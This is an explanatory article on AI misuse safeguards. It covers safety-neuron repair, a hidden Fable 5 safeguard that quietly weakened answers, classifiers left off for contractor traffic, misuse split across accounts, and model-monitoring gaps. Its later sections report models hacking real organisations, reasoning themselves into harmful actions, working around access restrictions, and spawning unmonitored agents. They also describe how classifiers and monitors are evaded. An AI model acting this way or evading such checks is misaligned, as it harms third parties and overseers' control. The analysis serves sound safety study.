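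In *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) repair the parameters instead. They look for neurons that matter for harmful prompts and exclude those that also matter for harmless ones. They score each neuron by multiplying the sum of its incoming weights by its average activity on 100 prompts. They select more neurons about a third of the way through the model, where the safety-trained version begins to differ most from the original.

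They then subtract the original model's weights from those of the safety-trained version and treat the difference as the direction of safety. They project the customising adapter's weights for the selected neurons onto this direction. This takes no further training, but it requires both versions of the model.

The repair changed 5.4% of the parameters in a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned on general instructions. The average harmfulness of the model's answers, which GPT-4o rated on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 2.94 to 1.02. The attack success rate, measured by a keyword test that looks for refusal phrases, fell from 55% to 14%. On Qwen2.5 7B, the repair changed 4.7% of the parameters, average harmfulness fell from 2.28 to 1.37, and the attack success rate fell from 25% to 14%.

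The repair was weaker on a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics. Its harmfulness score fell from 3.95 to 1.94, but 45% of attacks still succeeded by the keyword test, down from 58%. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by one percentage point.

Han and colleagues applied further repairs for animal abuse, child abuse and terrorism, and concluded that the earlier gains survived. Their keyword results do not fully support this. For harmful requests about privacy, the success rate fell from 34% to 14% after the first repair but rose to 36% after the last. GPT-4o's harmfulness scores for the same category stayed low, so the answers may have become milder without becoming refusals.

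Other methods aim to make repair routine for people who repeatedly customise open-weight models. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) propose a safety adapter that can be reused across tasks on models with the same architecture. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) addresses finished adapters that specialise a model but leave it without refusals, repairing their weights directly without their training data.

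### Fable 5's hidden safeguards

Anthropic planned to combine detection with changes to the model's behaviour in Fable 5 without telling users. The launch announcement in June 2026 described only the visible fallbacks. The system card, a longer technical document, described another safeguard, which *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes in full. This safeguard covered requests related to developing the most advanced language models, such as building pre-training systems or designing specialised chips.

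If the system detected such a request, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic said it might do this by altering the prompt, adding steering vectors, or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes adapters. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Like those of Chrabąszcz and Krishna, this system would use a detector to decide when to change the model's behaviour. Their systems were meant to make dangerous answers safer, but this one would make technical help worse and let the user believe it was the model's best effort.

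Anthropic imposed the restriction because it thought Fable 5 might help other developers build models as risky as Anthropic's own, possibly with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a company could ignore the ban.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the protests, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. A visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and making it robust takes time. The company said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

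*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds a related argument about automated attacks, some of which improve a prompt by checking whether each new version triggers a block. If the only sign of detection is a slightly worse answer, the attacker learns much less from each attempt. By the earlier arithmetic, the attacker could then need 200 tries instead of 30. But the essay also raises the question of why, given this advantage, Anthropic did not use hidden safeguards against cyberattacks, where misuse seems more urgent.

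The main objection was that a researcher who got a poor answer could not know whether the model had made a mistake or the system had deliberately weakened the answer. This doubt could affect many people outside the 0.03% of exchanges that Anthropic meant to target. In the Interconnects essay *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote that AI safety researchers could not tell whether their projects counted as frontier development and hesitated to use the model. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI". He also thought the different treatment of AI research made the safeguard look like protection against competitors.

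Hidden false alarms are also hard for Anthropic to correct. A user who sees a fallback notice can complain, but someone whose ordinary programming request triggered a hidden safeguard would not know to. Outsiders could not easily tell if the safeguard began to affect more kinds of work, and Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have been almost impossible for users to check.

Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that API users would receive a reason for each refusal. The company kept the restriction but made it visible, as Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out.

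Anthropic reasoned that a visible safeguard has to cover more requests than a hidden one, so the change probably caused more false alarms. One reader of the essay reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader wrote that the work was good and that they would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

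## What do the combined layers leave uncovered?

Refusal training, edits, probes and classifiers can stop a harmful answer only if the request passes through them and at least one of them can detect the harm. In 2026, AI companies disclosed cases where the classifiers never ran, where users split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces, and where a model did damage that no user had asked for.

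### Traffic that no classifier checked

Anthropic uses contractors, hired through outside vendors, to talk to its models and rate the answers. In May 2025 the company began releasing models with classifiers against biological weapons, but these classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' traffic until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) takes these details from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14.

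A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached any later review. When one flag turns off several layers, they all fail on the same requests. Bounty tests could not have revealed the fault, because testers attack a system whose classifiers are running.

Better classifiers do little to close such a gap. If a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks but runs on only 90% of them, it catches 85.5% overall. A detection rate of 99% would raise that only to 89.1%, and anyone using the unguarded route would still get past the classifier every time. Access to that route was probably not hard to get. Anthropic left vendors to vet the contractors, and it acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer.

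After finding the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months. Constantin reports that the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse. These results are fairly reassuring, but the check left out the model's answers, and a disguised request can look harmless without its answer.

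Anthropic's main worry is that similar gaps exist elsewhere, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The company also raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". thezvi adds that if people claim to have got around the classifiers, there's a good chance they found a route without classifiers rather than a jailbreak. In a smaller incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic checked its logs of what they did with the key and judged the risk to be low.

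### Projects split into harmless pieces

Classifiers usually judge one exchange or conversation at a time, so even when all of them are running, they can miss misuse that is spread across many. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, many of which no single exchange would have revealed. Apart from one distillation case, they involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. The company picked the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such misuse is.

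An Iranian operator with free accounts in 16 organisations used Claude to build surveillance software aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the operator also broke the work into ordinary web development tasks and spread them over smaller sessions, where the safeguards worked less consistently.

In another case, a company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Claude's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the company made money from it.

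Judging many requests together helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one user in 100,000 is building a weapon, and each of that user's requests is of a kind that weapon builders send twice as often as everyone else. A single request raises the odds to only 2 in 100,000. Twenty of them, if each is independent evidence, multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, so the user is about 91% likely to be building a weapon. But if the user spreads the twenty requests evenly over four accounts, the odds for each account rise only 32-fold, to about 1 in 3,100. The operator therefore has to link accounts to one another as well as requests to accounts.

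Anthropic's investigators do link related sessions, but often after Claude has already given much of the help. A group in northern Yemen split its work on guidance software for rockets and missiles across many sessions. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned within hours to ask Claude why it had failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

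The largest case was an attempt to distil Claude into competing models. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, roughly 850 each. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another.

Most of these exchanges concerned programming and reasoning, so a classifier for dangerous subjects would not flag them. Yet Anthropic's research suggests that a model trained on such answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even if the answers contain little about either. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model.

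### Finding patterns without keeping the data

Connecting requests over time requires storing them, but many companies in regulated industries want zero data retention, under which the system discards prompts and answers after analysing them. Anthropic introduced a retention rule for these customers on June 9, 2026, the day it released Fable 5. The rule covers its Mythos-class models. TechRadar reports that it set a retention period of 30 days and that regulated industries disliked it.

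Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November. Customers can keep the stored conversations in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys, while automated systems search them for misuse spread over many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that any alert goes to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads it.

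This arrangement suits a bank whose employee misuses the model, or a company whose access key a criminal has stolen. In one of the intrusions that Anthropic investigated, the attackers used a victim's key for about three weeks, and an alert to the victim might have ended the misuse much sooner. The arrangement is less useful if the customer is the culprit, or is a reseller that would rather keep its users than report them. A single project spread over several customers may also be hard to spot when each customer holds its own data.

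OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), this system instead alerts OpenAI itself, using a narrowly defined signal that leaves out the prompts and answers behind it. That should help more against a dishonest customer, but OpenAI would have to act on signals without seeing what triggered them, and some will be false alarms.

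### Verified access for biologists

Some requests remain ambiguous even with a full history, because the project itself could serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives five examples from biology. It withholds the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, and does not claim that the researchers meant harm.

| Project | What the classifiers did | Help the researchers got |
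|---|---|---|
| Changing how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of related research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work off stronger models | Analysis and study design from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| How orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family, disable immune defences | Let it through | A full grant application from Opus 5 in about an hour |
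| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them | Largely let it through | Building both |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Largely let it through | Design work and progress reports |

The classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them, which was to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so they did not cover research on new toxins. In the bird flu case, they left the researcher with two weak models, whose help Anthropic considers mostly clerical. The plan in the orthopoxvirus project was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but knowing which genes disable the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen that effect.

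The chikungunya case also shows how much wording matters. Claude helped edit the later documents, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function instead of gains. Meanwhile, the platform that served these researchers had begun sending biology prompts to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic had banned the associated accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

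Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits of advanced biology and prevent the harm, and that the safe way to offer such abilities is through programmes for trusted users, such as its Life Sciences Verification Program. These programmes can use evidence about the person and the institution to distinguish between two people who send the same question.

Verification, though, establishes who somebody is and only partly what their work is for. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Anthropic also mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could pass any identity check and answer every question about intent honestly.

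Approved access also becomes a target for theft. Anthropic reports that criminal groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic therefore wants to keep some data from verified users too, so it can detect changes in how an approved account behaves.

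A strict programme will exclude some honest scientists, including those in countries that Anthropic does not serve. The company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Harms that nobody has listed

An operator can verify users and monitor accounts only for harms it has thought of. Edits and classifiers have the same limitation because developers build both from examples. A classifier's examples come from its constitution, so a harm missing from the rules will also be missing from the harmful examples. It may even appear among the permitted examples, as ransomware did in the rules for Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier. Among the editing methods, DINM requires a harmful prompt and a safe answer, RMU requires a collection of hazardous text, and Kasliwal and colleagues make a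 separate edit for each category of harm.

A use that a company's terms prohibit remains uncovered until somebody turns the ban into training data. Anthropic's policy already prohibited weapons development when the group in Yemen and several others used Claude for it. Anthropic has since launched new classifiers to detect work on weapons and powerful explosives more reliably.

DINM edits and Claude's self-assessment both carried over to some kinds of harm missing from their examples, so the limit is not absolute. But the researchers could measure this only because they had test cases for those harms, and nobody can measure how well a safeguard handles a kind of harm that hasn't been described yet.

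Automated testing helps with a narrower problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system to look for jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers. In October 2026 the company declared that it had met its goal of having this system match or exceed the combined findings of its bounty testers. Such a system can find new ways of asking for a listed harm, but people still have to decide which harms to list.

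New entries often come from misuse that has already happened. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that learns of suspicious activity from detection tools, partner organisations and public sources, bans the accounts and passes its findings to the people who build the safeguards. This works reasonably well for scams, which tend to be repeated and do limited damage each time, but it would work poorly for a new kind of biological weapon, because the first use could do great damage.

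### When the model itself misbehaves

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were meant to run in a simulation, and the models had been told so, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic had deliberately left off the cybersecurity safeguards it ships with its products, because they would have made it impossible to measure what the models could do.

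The companies involved were slow to notice. The earliest incident took place in April, and Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time of its announcement, and neither had detected the intrusion. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Anthropic that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

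The missing classifiers might well have stopped some of this. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block exploits and other attack code, whoever asks for it. But they would also have blocked the simulated attacks, since the same commands can be used to attack a practice machine or a real company. The important difference was whether the target was real and had agreed to the test. A rule that stops the test machines from connecting to anything outside would enforce that difference much more reliably than a system that reads text.

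Such classifiers are also not built to judge how a model reasons about its task. Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that the environment was not real and published the package. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, as well as a security failure by the company.

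Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes milder cases that did not involve hacking tests that went wrong. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its browsing tool. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious and found minimal effects. A web address or a completed form contains nothing that a classifier for weapons or malware is built to detect.

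An edit against recklessness would be hard to make for a similar reason. Recklessness shows in how a model weighs a whole situation over many steps, so a single prompt paired with a safe answer can't represent it. The edit by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reduced lying when the model was told to lie, but not lying that arose from incentives, which is closer to what happened here.

Developers therefore use separate monitors that judge a model's actions. thezvi describes Anthropic's system for its own staff's use of Claude. Other Claude models read samples of the traffic afterwards, looking for deception, sabotage and actions that go against what the user wanted. A second stage removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 sessions a week. The second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases.

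The monitors also have gaps. One employee, whose use of Claude nobody was monitoring, gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive material. The agent started more agents, which were also unmonitored and did not have to ask for permission. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

Reviewing sessions afterwards cannot prevent damage either. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments where models run. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams.

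### Why Anthropic paused new releases

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, says the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) also links the pause to misuse by bad actors.

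This judgement is less favourable than the bounty tests alone would suggest, since testers had only one high-risk success against Cunningham and colleagues' last system. The two are compatible because those tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Anthropic has to protect against misuse in many other subjects. The same miss rate also does more harm when the model behind the filter is more capable.

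Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model. Amodei said it could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

No other leading developer appears to have made general release depend on better misuse filters in this way. The nearest parallel is OpenAI, which also paused some training after its own models took unauthorised actions. Fortune (2026) found that the two companies gave similar explanations of what had gone wrong. When presenting Private Safety Processing, OpenAI also acknowledged that the risks of more capable models often appear only over time and not in a single prompt and answer.

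Pausing releases keeps a new model away from outsiders who might misuse it, but the company's own staff can still use it. Anthropic has an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it does not plan to release. For such a model, misuse by customers is no longer the main concern, and safety depends much more on monitoring what the model does and limiting what it can access.
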